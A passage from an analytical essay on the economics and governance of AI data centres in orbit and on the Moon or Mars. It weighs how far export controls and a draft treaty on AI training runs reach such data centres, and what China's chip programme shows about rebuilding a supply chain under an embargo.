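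When chips die, the solar panels and radiators that served them go to waste, so Forethought adds 38 percent, the share of chips lost in five years, to the cost of everything except the chips. Cheap silicon solar cells also lose about 8 percent of their output a year in orbit, but chip failures reduce the cluster's demand for power at nearly the same rate.

### Why satellites are better at running models than training them

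In a training run, thousands of accelerators work on different batches of data and then combine their corrections to the model before starting the next step. Suppose each satellite holds a copy of a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes per correction, each satellite must send 16 trillion bits at every step. Today's links between satellites carry at most about 100 billion bits a second, so sending the corrections once would take about 160 seconds, while an entire step in a large training run on Earth can take less than ten seconds.

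Suncatcher would fly the satellites within about a kilometre of each other, where laser links might carry one or two trillion bits a second. The same transfer would then take 8 to 16 seconds. That is close to usable, but each satellite would have to hold its position and keep its lasers on target during the transfer. Starcloud's docked modules would avoid these problems by using cables, although nobody has assembled anything like them in space.

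Software could also relax the limit. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, lets groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before exchanging updates. It matched ordinary training in tests with eight groups, though those tests used small models.

Running a finished model is much easier because one satellite can answer a request without consulting the others. The same is largely true of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the successful attempts. Satellites could make most attempts separately, so "inference only" may be a looser restriction than it sounds.

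### On the ground, with cables and technicians

A data centre on the Moon or Mars could use the same cables and switches as one on Earth, so bandwidth would not stop it from training large models.

Repairs would help nearly as much. If a server needs eight working H100s and 9 percent of the remaining H100s fail each year, only 2.3 percent of unrepaired servers would still work after five years. A technician or a capable robot could keep 62 percent of the servers running by moving the surviving H100s into fewer servers. But an accelerator's memory is in the same package as its processor, so when a memory stack fails, the settlement needs a replacement accelerator.

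Radiation on the surface of the Moon and Mars is fairly mild for chips. China's Chang'e 4 lander measured about 12 rads a year on the Moon, and NASA's Curiosity rover measured about 8 on Mars. The Moon and Mars are both far from the belts of trapped particles around Earth that cause most of the dose in orbit. Solar storms would add to these doses, but a settlement could bury its computers under a metre or two of soil.

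Supplying power is harder. A 36-megawatt data centre near the Moon's equator would need 64,000 tonnes of batteries, at 200 watt-hours per kilogram, to run through the two-week night. It would be far cheaper to switch the data centre off at night, though a 100-day training run would then take about 200 days. A few ridges near the poles have sunlight for most of the year, and nuclear reactors would work anywhere. On Mars the nights are short, but sunlight is less than half as strong as near Earth, and dust storms can dim it for weeks.

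### How many chips?

The formula used earlier for older chips also gives the size of the stockpile needed for a training run. At 40 percent of its theoretical speed, an H100 completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. Completing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time therefore takes about 29,000 H100s, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the proposed treaty, takes about 290.

The table also gives mass and power, based on the H100 server and lunar reactor described earlier. For orbit, Forethought's slow scenario implies about 41 kilograms per kilowatt, including solar panels and radiators, if each launch carries 150 tonnes.

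| | Run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100s needed | 290 | 29,000 |
| Mass of servers, tonnes | 5 | 470 |
| Power, megawatts | 0.36 | 36 |
| Complete orbital data centre, tonnes | 15 | 1,500 |
| Servers and reactors on the Moon, tonnes | 59 | 5,900 |
| H100s working after five years | 180 | 18,000 |
| H100s working after ten years | 110 | 11,000 |

The larger stock would fit on ten Starships to low Earth orbit. Sending it to the Moon with its reactors would take about 60. At Forethought's prices, the computing hardware would cost around $0.9 billion. Launching the orbital version would add $2.2 billion at $1,500 per kilogram, or $150 million at $100 per kilogram. A government or a large company could afford the orbital version even at the higher launch price.

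The losses would slow the cluster down but not make it useless. After five years, the surviving chips would need 160 days for a run that originally took 100, and after ten years they would need 257. To keep all 29,000 chips working for ten years, the owner would have to bring about 27,000 spares. That is cheaper than installing 74,000 at the start so that 29,000 are left at the end, and chips in storage should fail much less often than chips in use.

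An owner who only wants to run models could do more with the stock. Suppose a model needs 200 billion operations to produce each token (a piece of text a little shorter than a word), and the chips reach 10 percent of their theoretical speed. The full cluster would produce 14.5 million tokens a second, enough to run 290,000 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each. Ten years later, it could still run about 110,000 copies.

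### Old chips and better algorithms

While the chips wear out, researchers find ways to get more from them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *b*

where *k* measures how much extra computing helps and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.3 a year. Together, these figures mean that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, which is faster than the threefold estimate used earlier.

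The yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50, depending on which family of Meta's models supplies *k*. The next table shows how long 290 H100s, still losing 9 percent a year, would take to do what originally required 29,000.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Years for 290 H100s to match 29,000 |
| --- | --- |
| None | Never |
| 2 times | 7.7 |
| 3 times | 4.6 |
| 6 times | 2.7 |
| 50 times | 1.2 |

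Unless algorithmic progress is near the very bottom of the range, a small stock of imported chips will eventually be enough to reach any fixed level of capability below whatever limit algorithms have, provided the owner keeps enough of the chips working.

A settlement that had all of Earth's algorithms but no new chips would fall behind Earth. Ho and colleagues find that the best models gain 0.55 units a year from better algorithms and more computing together. The settlement's models would gain about 0.28. After five years they would have gained 1.4 units, two and a half times the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, while Earth's would have gained 2.75. The settlement's best model would then be about 2.4 years behind Earth's, and after ten years it would be 4.9 years behind.

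This penalty is surprisingly small, given that after five years the settlement has less than a thousandth of the computing power of Earth's leading developers. It is small because the formula uses a logarithm, so each tenfold increase in computing power is worth the same amount. Even if no chips had failed, the settlement would be less than two months closer to the frontier after five years.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If better methods caused the acceleration, a settlement that learned those methods would also make faster progress in AI.

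In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published related evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. So with Anthropic's methods and data, 29,000 H100s could train such a model in 100 days.

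In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls this really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. A commenter points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have used more. The figure also covers only the training of the models themselves, and developers use much more computing on experiments along the way.

### Where the new algorithms would come from

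The calculations so far give the settlement every new algorithm that Earth discovers. Without them, it would have to do its own research, and research takes chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

speed of progress ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research computing⁰·⁴⁵

Suppose, generously, that the settlement had as much research labour, human or AI, as Earth, and that Earth's algorithms improved sixfold a year.

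| Settlement's research computing, compared with Earth's | Yearly gain from its own algorithms | Gain after losing 9% of its chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 6 times | 5.5 times |
| A tenth | 1.9 times | 1.7 times |
| A hundredth | 1.25 times | 1.14 times |
| A thousandth | 1.08 times | 0.99 times |

With a thousandth of Earth's research computing, the settlement would find improvements about as fast as its chips failed. In practice it would do worse, because AI researchers would have to run on the same chips as the experiments. The exponents are guesses, but Kaplan also thinks computing is perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though he credits algorithms with most of the recent gains.

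A small cluster might also benefit less from what Earth discovers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many new algorithms help little in small training runs but much more in large ones. Ho and colleagues assume an improvement is worth the same at every scale because they lacked the data to test this. The owner of 290 chips would lose more of the benefit than the owner of 29,000.

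A settlement could avoid much of the research, and some of the training, by importing finished models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. NASA's laser experiment on the Psyche spacecraft sent more than 6 million bits a second to Earth from 390 million kilometres away, which is close to the greatest distance between Earth and Mars. At that speed, a link to Mars could deliver the model in about two weeks.

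The settlement could then improve the model. In Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical scores for predicting text, the skill taught in the first stage of training. But their scores for general capability rose from 127 to 142.5 and then 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. If the settlement imported a model that had finished only the first stage, it would have to do just the later training, which needs fewer exchanges between machines than the first stage does.

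Training data is even easier to bring. Fifteen trillion tokens of text, about what Meta used for its Llama 3 models, take up roughly 60 terabytes, which fits on a few drives. The data would go out of date, and the settlement would have little new human writing to add. It could generate new mathematics and programming problems and check the answers automatically, but new data for medicine or engineering would require experiments, and so laboratories as well as chips.

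## Do Earth's controls reach chips in space?

A stock of 290 H100s weighs about five tonnes with its servers, a small part of one Starship load. To control these chips, a government has to stop them before launch or keep some leverage over the people who run them afterwards. American law gives three agencies a total of five points at which they can do this.

| Point | Agency | What it mainly considers | Main limit |
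| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sale | BIS | Where the buyer and its parent company are based | Applies to exports and to transfers abroad |
| Export | BIS | Whether the chip leaves the country | A launch into space does not count |
| Launch licence | FAA | Whether the rocket endangers people or property | Does not cover foreign companies launching from abroad |
| Payload review | FAA | Whether the cargo threatens safety, national security or foreign policy | Has no specific test for AI chips |
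| Operation | FCC | Whether radio signals interfere | Ignores what the satellite computes |

BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. The FAA is the Federal Aviation Administration.

### A launch is not an export

Export controls on advanced chips depend on the buyer's identity as well as the destination. In May guidance, BIS (2026) described a licence requirement for chips meant for any company whose headquarters, or ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or "Country Group D:5". That group consists of countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The rules also cover many chips made in Taiwan, because TSMC uses American technology.

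The January 2025 version of BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* includes "launching a spacecraft, launch vehicle, payload, or other item into space", so an American company can send any number of accelerators into orbit from Florida without an export licence. Shipping them to a launch site in another country is still an ordinary export.

The exemption is reasonable for most satellites, because the owner normally keeps control after launch. But under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a person in the United States who transfers the registration, control or ownership of a spacecraft to a person in, or a national of, a D:5 country is exporting it, even though nothing is shipped. So an American company would be exporting an orbital data centre if it sold it to a Chinese buyer, but not if it sold it to a French one. The rule is stricter for spacecraft that service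 or assemble others, which count as exports when transferred to a person from any other country.

The wording of these provisions leaves some cases unclear. Suppose a Chinese-owned company registered in Delaware buys accelerators in the United States, builds its own satellite and launches it from Florida. The chips never leave the country by land, sea or air, and nobody transfers a finished spacecraft, so it is hard to find an export under either section. The most obvious way to stop the launch is the FAA's payload review, because the agency consults other departments about national security and can refuse approval. The transfer rule also covers only spacecraft, so it might not apply if someone landed servers on the Moon and sold them there separately from any spacecraft.

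If a Chinese company already has the chips, whether it bought, smuggled or made them, it can launch them on a Chinese rocket without approval from any American agency.

### Renting computing in orbit

A company can use chips it doesn't own. On 19 November, the United States brought in a rule against supplying large amounts of computing to Chinese companies from data centres abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in Macau or D:5 countries, a group that includes China. A chip's total processing performance is its speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores 15,840, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

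The threshold applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator could not avoid it by spreading chips over many satellites that share work. The launch exemption could still leave a gap. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers data centres "wherever located", but the licence requirement begins with an export, a reexport (a shipment from one foreign country to another) or a transfer within a foreign country.

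If a manufacturer ships chips from Taiwan to Mexico for assembly, knowing that the chips will serve Chinese customers from orbit, it may need a licence for that shipment. But if the operator finds its Chinese customers only after an American launch, there may be no later transaction that the rule covers, because the chips are already in space and orbit is not a foreign country. BIS could close this gap by adding a sentence about space to the rule. When it announced the rule, BIS (2026) said the aim was to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres "in third countries".

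The FCC has more continuous control over American satellites because their operators need its permission to use radio frequencies. But its approval of SpaceX's Starmind network shows that this power is narrow in practice. The agency treated effects on astronomy and the environment as outside its jurisdiction, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*. SpaceX must report twice a year how many satellites it has deployed, how many communicated with Earth and how many it removed from operation, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026). The FCC could not tell from those figures whether a satellite had begun a forbidden training run.

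The FCC is also making approval easier. Under reforms that Breaking Defense (2026) covered in July, the agency presumes that some satellite applications serve the public interest if they meet set criteria. The reforms also require operators to share data about where objects are in space, which would help a future inspectorate find satellites but not learn what they were computing.

### Ghost ships and flags

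The main international law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bars countries from claiming territory in space. But Article VI makes each state responsible for the space activities of its companies and citizens, and requires the appropriate state to authorise and continually supervise them. Under Article VIII, the state that has an object on its register keeps jurisdiction and control over the object and any personnel aboard, whether it is in orbit or on the Moon.

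Vishal Sharma, a lawyer and engineer who works on AI governance, nevertheless warns of "Legal Ghost Ships" in JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026). These are orbital processors that governments can't easily inspect, sanction or shut down. A court on Earth can't send anyone to seize a server in orbit. If a satellite registered in the United States leaks the data of people in India, the treaty does not oblige the American government to enforce Indian privacy law.

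Joseph Yaffe, an executive at the space company Aetherflux, compares satellites to ships instead. On the high seas, a ship is under the law of the country whose flag it flies. Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026) sets out his proposal to apply the same rule to a satellite's computers and data. Ground stations would act as customs posts, and flying over a country would not bring the satellite under its laws. Yaffe's industry would benefit from one set of rules instead of 190, but his reading of Article VIII is sound for the hardware.

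The two men disagree less than their metaphors suggest. Yaffe accepts that the status of data in orbit is uncertain, which is why he wants a new rule, and Sharma accepts that the United States has jurisdiction over SpaceX's satellites. Sharma's stronger point is that other countries have little power over those satellites. But his claim that states have no way to shut them down is too strong, because even if a court can't seize a satellite, it can order the company's staff to switch it off.

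Controls on AI in orbit therefore depend heavily on which country registers the satellite. Shipowners have long used "flags of convenience", registering their ships in countries with light oversight. This is somewhat harder in space because only a launching state can register an object. However, a state counts as a launching state if it launches the object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility, so a company could look for a lenient government willing to arrange a launch on its behalf.

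Yaffe wants the law to treat American satellites as American soil for export control, but he does not discuss how this flag-state rule could also affect rentals. Renting out an orbital data centre would then resemble renting out one in Virginia, and the November rule is aimed at data centres abroad. Congress or BIS would probably need a separate rule on remote customers.

### A draft treaty for Earth

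Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need no permission. Sixteen H100s, the most they would allow outside monitored facilities, would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, writes the same limits into treaty articles. An international agency would run the system. The draft also sets a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of an existing model. Sixteen H100s could reach that limit in six months.

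The draft articles arguably cover chips on satellites, although they contain no provision for computing in space. Each country's duty to gather its chips into declared sites applies throughout its "jurisdiction", and Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty gives a country jurisdiction over the satellites on its register. However, the articles mention satellites only as a way of watching Earth, and the article that permits force refers to superintelligence developed "anywhere on earth".

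Orbital data centres would not fit the draft's rules well. Groups of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, must be open to physical inspection, and one suggested standard is that inspectors can reach them from an international airport within 12 hours. Satellites that are each under the size limit could exceed it together, because the draft counts chips as one cluster if the links between their machines carry more than 25 billion bits a second in total. If the agency can't verify how a cluster is being used, the owner has to switch it off. The draft doesn't mention orbital data centres, but taken literally it might ban most of them.

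Its other provisions vary a great deal in how well they would work away from Earth:

| Provision | Satellite registered by a member state | Settlement outside the agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Track new chips from the fab onwards | Works until launch | Works until the settlement makes its own |
| Give 14 days' notice before moving chips | Inspectors can watch technicians seal them into the satellite | Works only for cargo from member states |
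| Normally refuse sales to outsiders | Does not apply | Blocks legal purchases |
| Allow physical inspection | Impractical | Needs the settlers' consent |
| Switch off chips that inspectors can't verify | Telescopes could check for heat | Earth can see some activity but can't enforce the rule |
| Destroy chips only under supervision | Radar can follow a satellite's re-entry | Nobody on Earth can confirm it |
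| Disable or hand over clusters during the 12 months' notice before leaving the agreement | The owner can bring the satellite down | On Mars, there may be no ship in time |

The provisions that work best apply before launch, so they do not require anyone to visit the chips later. However, they depend on every fab and launch company taking part.

A satellite that is legal at launch could later become illegal, because the draft lets the agency's head lower the permitted cluster size immediately in an emergency. The lower limit can last up to 30 days before the agency's council has to agree to it. An owner on Earth could move chips into a monitored site, but an owner with chips in space couldn't bring them back that quickly. It would be safer to set the limit for space well below the limit for Earth, or to require a reliable off switch in every cluster before launch.

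### Checking without an inspector

Some monitoring works at a distance because computing takes power and almost all of that power becomes heat. In orbit, the 29,000 H100s needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would require around 57,000 square metres of radiator at 20°C, about eight football pitches. A satellite or cluster that large would be easy to find, and a good infrared telescope could confirm that it was switched on.

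A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is much easier to hide. It would take 290 H100s and 570 square metres of radiator, a little more than two tennis courts. A lunar town that already gave off several megawatts could run the chips without giving off much more heat. An observer on Earth also couldn't tell from the heat whether the chips were being used for a forbidden training run or for ordinary use of a finished model.

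Distinguishing them would require information from the chips themselves. Sharma proposes building cryptographically protected "observer algorithms" into the hardware to prove that it follows the rules. Yaffe would make flag-state protection conditional on cryptographic evidence that nobody had tampered with the machine. The renewable chip licences that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe would go further. A 22-minute radio delay from Mars would not matter for a licence that lasted a month.

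Scher and colleagues doubt that such methods are ready. They expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first. They also think that owners of chips in unknown locations could probably defeat remote checks, for example by refusing the necessary software update.

This problem is different in orbit because a satellite's location is usually known and its hardware is hard for anyone to reach, including its owner. If inspectors checked the locks on the chips and watched technicians seal the satellite, the owner couldn't easily open and rewire it later. Attackers could still target the software by radio. A servicing spacecraft might also replace the locked parts, which gives governments a good reason to control servicing craft more tightly than ordinary satellites, as the export rules already do.

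A settlement with technicians has no such obstacle. People who can replace a failed accelerator can also spend years trying to bypass its lock, with nobody watching. Locks might delay them, but it would be unwise to rely on the delay lasting decades.

The Outer Space Treaty offers one right of access that might help. Article XII requires stations and equipment on the Moon and other celestial bodies to be open to visitors from other member states, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. It does not apply to satellites in orbit. Inspectors with a rocket ready could reach the Moon within days, but a Martian settlement would usually have months or years to hide its chips after learning of a visit.

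If monitoring found a violation, the draft treaty would allow members to sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware as a last resort. Jamming a satellite's radio might cut off its customers, but it would not stop a training run already under way. Destroying the satellite would stop the run, but at the risk of scattering debris among thousands of other satellites. An attack on a lunar or Martian data centre would take much longer to prepare and might kill people who depended on the same power and cooling.

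### Owners, customers and rockets

Governments can also pressure whoever owns and runs the chips. For an orbital data centre operated from Earth, this may be more effective than withholding spare parts. Courts can seize its owners' bank accounts, factories and other property, and its engineers are subject to some country's laws. If each H100 in the 29,000-chip cluster rented for $2 an hour, customers would pay about $500 million a year. A ban on buying the cluster's services could remove that income within days, whereas blocking replacement chips would take years to have a comparable effect.

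Foreign investors could also influence space companies. *In space, everyone can hear you stream* (LaRivee and Petit, 2026) cites reports that Gulf investors put $15 billion to $17 billion into SpaceX's $85 billion share offering in June. That is about a fifth of the offering but less than 1 percent of a company then valued at nearly $1.8 trillion, so the shares alone give them little control. LaRivee and Petit worry more about investors who fund both American and Chinese space companies and could become intermediaries between them. They want the US committee that screens foreign investments for security risks to extend its reviews to space companies and their data partnerships.

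SpaceX's dominance of launch gives the American government a single company to regulate. Even OneWeb and Amazon Leo, the main rivals of Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, rely on SpaceX's rockets (Tokos 2026, *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*). An order to SpaceX could stop many of its competitors' deployments as well as its own.

This concentration also gives SpaceX leverage. A government that depends on SpaceX for launches may hesitate to punish it, and the company can decide which AI developers get cheap access to orbit. Tokos mentions a comparison with the chartered trading companies of the 17th century, which used gaps in regulation to dominate important infrastructure and influence diplomacy. The American government's advantage would shrink if another country developed a cheap heavy rocket. Chinese launch services are already gaining market share, according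 to LaRivee and Petit.

Most of this leverage weakens once a settlement has its own population and economy. Staff who live there permanently don't have to fear arrest at work, though they may still have relatives, savings or citizenship on Earth. Shareholders on Earth may legally own the data centre, but they can't make the settlers obey them. A government can seize the settlement's property on Earth only once, and after that it can't use the property as a threat. Banning customers on Earth from buying the settlement's computing hurts a settlement that sells to them, but has no effect on one that uses its chips for its own research.

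Legal authority would also become less clear. The jurisdiction rule in Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty applies to objects launched into space, so it does not plainly cover a chip made on the Moon from local silicon. States would still be responsible for their citizens' activities under Article VI, but a settlement that declared independence would probably deny that its people were citizens of any other state.

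Trade would preserve some of Earth's influence, because a settlement that earned much of its income from Earth would lose a lot in a serious dispute. Launch services would also matter for as long as the settlement needed people or cargo from Earth. If the settlers owned their ships, governments could still deny them landing sites, fuel and goods on Earth, but could no longer ground the fleet with an order to SpaceX.

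## What does China's chip programme show about escaping supply controls?

China has faced a partial chip embargo since 2018. No off-world settlement has faced one, so China's response is the best available test of how fast a cut-off industry can rebuild the chip supply chain. After eight years, China makes useful AI accelerators in large numbers, but it still relies on foreign lithography machines and mostly foreign memory.

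### What the controls took away

| Date | Measure | What it denied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2018 | US blacklists the memory maker Fujian Jinhua | American tools and engineers |
| 2019 | The Netherlands, under US pressure, lets ASML's licence to export an EUV machine lapse | EUV lithography |
| May 2019 | US blacklists Huawei, a maker of phones, network equipment and chips | American parts and software |
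| May 2020 | US bars foreign firms from using American technology to make Huawei's chips | TSMC's fabs |
| December 2020 | US blacklists SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker | Tools for its most advanced chips |
| October 2022 | US controls cover the whole country | Leading accelerators, advanced tools, help from American engineers |
| 2023 | Wider US rules; Dutch and Japanese tool controls | Slower accelerators designed to pass the 2022 limits; newer lithography machines |
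| December 2024 | US controls on high-bandwidth memory | Memory for Chinese accelerators |
| January 2026 | US allows some mid-range accelerators case by case | Nothing new; this was a partial retreat |
| November 2026 | US rule on remote access and resale | Rented computing abroad, chips through five countries |

Jinhua had a nearly finished fab full of American machines, but the project stalled within months when the toolmakers withdrew their engineers. The rest of the industry had more warning, and China imported about 180 DUV (deep ultraviolet) lithography machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Chinese fabs can still legally buy one older model, though a bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would stop that.

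### Seven nanometres without EUV

In 2023 SMIC made a 7-nanometre phone chip for Huawei, about five years after TSMC pioneered that node, according to *Semiconductors*, an overview by MERICS, a German institute for China studies. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* reports that SMIC used DUV machines it had stockpiled from ASML. The best of these are immersion machines, which put a film of water between the lens and the wafer. They can print 28-nanometre-class chips in one pass, but 7-nanometre-class chips take several, which lowers the yield (the share of chips that work).

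Progress since then has been slow. AI Futures Project reports that SMIC has tried to move to 5 nanometres but apparently can't get a viable yield. TSMC began production at that node in 2020 and now makes 2-nanometre chips, so SMIC's five-year lag has grown. SMIC also takes longer to make its chips. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that one of Huawei's Ascend accelerators takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to packaged chip, compared with about three at TSMC for a similar node.

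Even so, processors are no longer the main constraint. The research firm SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity for 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies (pieces of processor silicon) in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. If each wafer yielded only 25 good dies, the plan would take 64,000 wafers, or about one month of SMIC's advanced capacity at the 2026 rate.

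### Borrowed dies and scarce memory

Huawei's past sales are weaker evidence of China's ability to make chips than they seem. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company shipped 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. But The Decoder reports that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC-made dies by getting around export controls. The 910C, its main accelerator in 2025, uses two dies. Even if every accelerator from both years had used two, Huawei would have needed about 2.6 million dies, all of which could have come from the TSMC stockpile.

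Memory came from a stockpile as well. Chinese firms accumulated about 11.4 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory from Samsung, according to Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report*. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so that is enough for 1.4 million accelerators.

China is only starting to make its own replacement. In October, CXMT, its biggest memory maker, planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type of high-bandwidth memory, within two months. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) gives the company's yield as 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK hynix. At 25 percent, CXMT has to make 2.8 times as many chips as SK hynix to get the same number of working ones. In testing, its memory also performed more like the previous generation. Huawei and three other Chinese companies raised the prices of their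 AI chips by 20 to 50 percent in September as memory costs rose.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory and slower substitutes. If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. After that, Epoch AI expects the memory gap to narrow and Huawei's weaker processors to become the main limit.

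These estimates could be too low. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that Huawei already ships accelerators with own-brand high-bandwidth memory and has not named the manufacturer. *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (TechNode, 2026) reports that Huawei also plans to present a design whose data connections are twice as dense as those in the two companies' current products. But a good design does not solve the yield problem, and Downing finds no Chinese company making this memory in volume. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September Huawei brought forward the training version of its next accelerator by nine months while admitting that it could not meet demand.

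### Replacing the toolmakers

China's main state chip fund has invested more than 686 billion yuan (€87.5 billion) since 2014, according to MERICS, and local governments and private investors have added more. By comparison, ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. The Chinese figure covers the whole chip industry, and ASML's excludes much of what its suppliers and customers spent, but China clearly doesn't lack money.

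The results vary by type of tool. The memory maker YMTC bought about half its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted the company in 2022. It is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning tools have all sold far more since the controls began.

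Lithography has been much harder. SMEE, a state-backed company in Shanghai, has worked on DUV machines since 2002. It built a 90-nanometre prototype in 2011 but has not managed to sell it commercially. A different state-owned company reportedly began mass-producing immersion machines in 2026, aiming to make about five that year and 20 in 2027. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) adds that some critical parts still come from Japan. ASML makes about 130 machines a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

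### The EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed an EUV machine in early 2025. The machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

Former ASML engineers built the machine by reverse-engineering their old employer's products. Some worked under false names and had identity cards in those names. China had been recruiting chip experts from abroad since 2019, with signing bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000. Reuters' sources said the project would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

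The team took parts from older ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer. It also used restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates took lithography parts apart and put them back together while cameras filmed their desks. They earned a bonus for each part they reassembled successfully.

ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. The Chinese team failed to build one that small, and its machine is many times larger, filling nearly an entire factory floor. The Chinese machine's greatest weakness is its optics, because the team has struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to Zeiss's.

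China's light source is also behind ASML's. In October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed one with 90 percent Chinese components and an output of 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML needed 250 watts to process 125 wafers an hour. Langdao Silex promises a commercial product in three to five years, but the experts in Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) doubt that China will have a viable machine within a decade. They suspect that such announcements are partly meant to attract funding and persuade Washington that the controls are futile.

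### How long the last step took ASML

Reuters dates ASML's first EUV prototype to 2001, but *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML's own history, says a small team started building it that year.

| Year | ASML's progress |
| --- | --- |
| 1997 | EUV programme begins |
| 2001 | Work on a prototype begins |
| 2006 | First prototypes go to research centres in Belgium and New York |
| 2008 | Researchers make the first full-field test chips |
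| 2010 | First pre-production machine goes to Samsung |
| 2013 | First production machine ships |
| 2019 | First commercial products with EUV-made chips go on sale |

Eleven years passed between EUV test chips and products. ASML says its 2010 machine produced one watt of EUV light. The company had to raise that output and make the machines reliable and productive enough to be worth buying. Meanwhile, chipmakers learned to use them and adapted their masks, resists and design software.

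If China made working chips with its own EUV machines in 2028 to 2030 and then took as long as ASML did to reach commercial use, it would get there in 2039 to 2041. If it took half as long, it would get there around 2034 to 2036. So a working chip in 2030 would not contradict forecasts that put commercial EUV much later.

AI Futures Project made two estimates from ASML's history. ASML and its partners took 23 years from the first industrial consortium to 5-nanometre production. If China's effort began in 2015 or 2021, the same pace gives 2038 or 2044. The second method treats the Shenzhen machine as equivalent to ASML's prototypes of 2006 to 2008 and gives 2037 to 2039. For DUV machines that can make 7-nanometre chips at commercial scale, both methods point to the mid-2030s. (The forecast came out before the news about mass production of immersion machines, which is a reason to move the DUV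 date somewhat earlier.)

ASML's history alone is weak evidence for a forecast. China doesn't have to repeat ASML's mistakes, such as trying xenon as a fuel before settling on tin, and it can use AI for software and simulation. But ASML had Zeiss for optics, TRUMPF for lasers and the world's best chipmakers to test its machines. I therefore think the late 2030s is a reasonable central estimate, with a real chance of the early 2030s if AI greatly speeds up engineering.

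### Leaks

China still obtains some of the goods that the controls restrict. Besides the TSMC dies and second-hand lithography parts, its companies have bought high-bandwidth memory through unofficial channels, sometimes for several times the normal price. Smuggling at such prices can sustain a research project or a modest production line, but supplying an industry this way is expensive.

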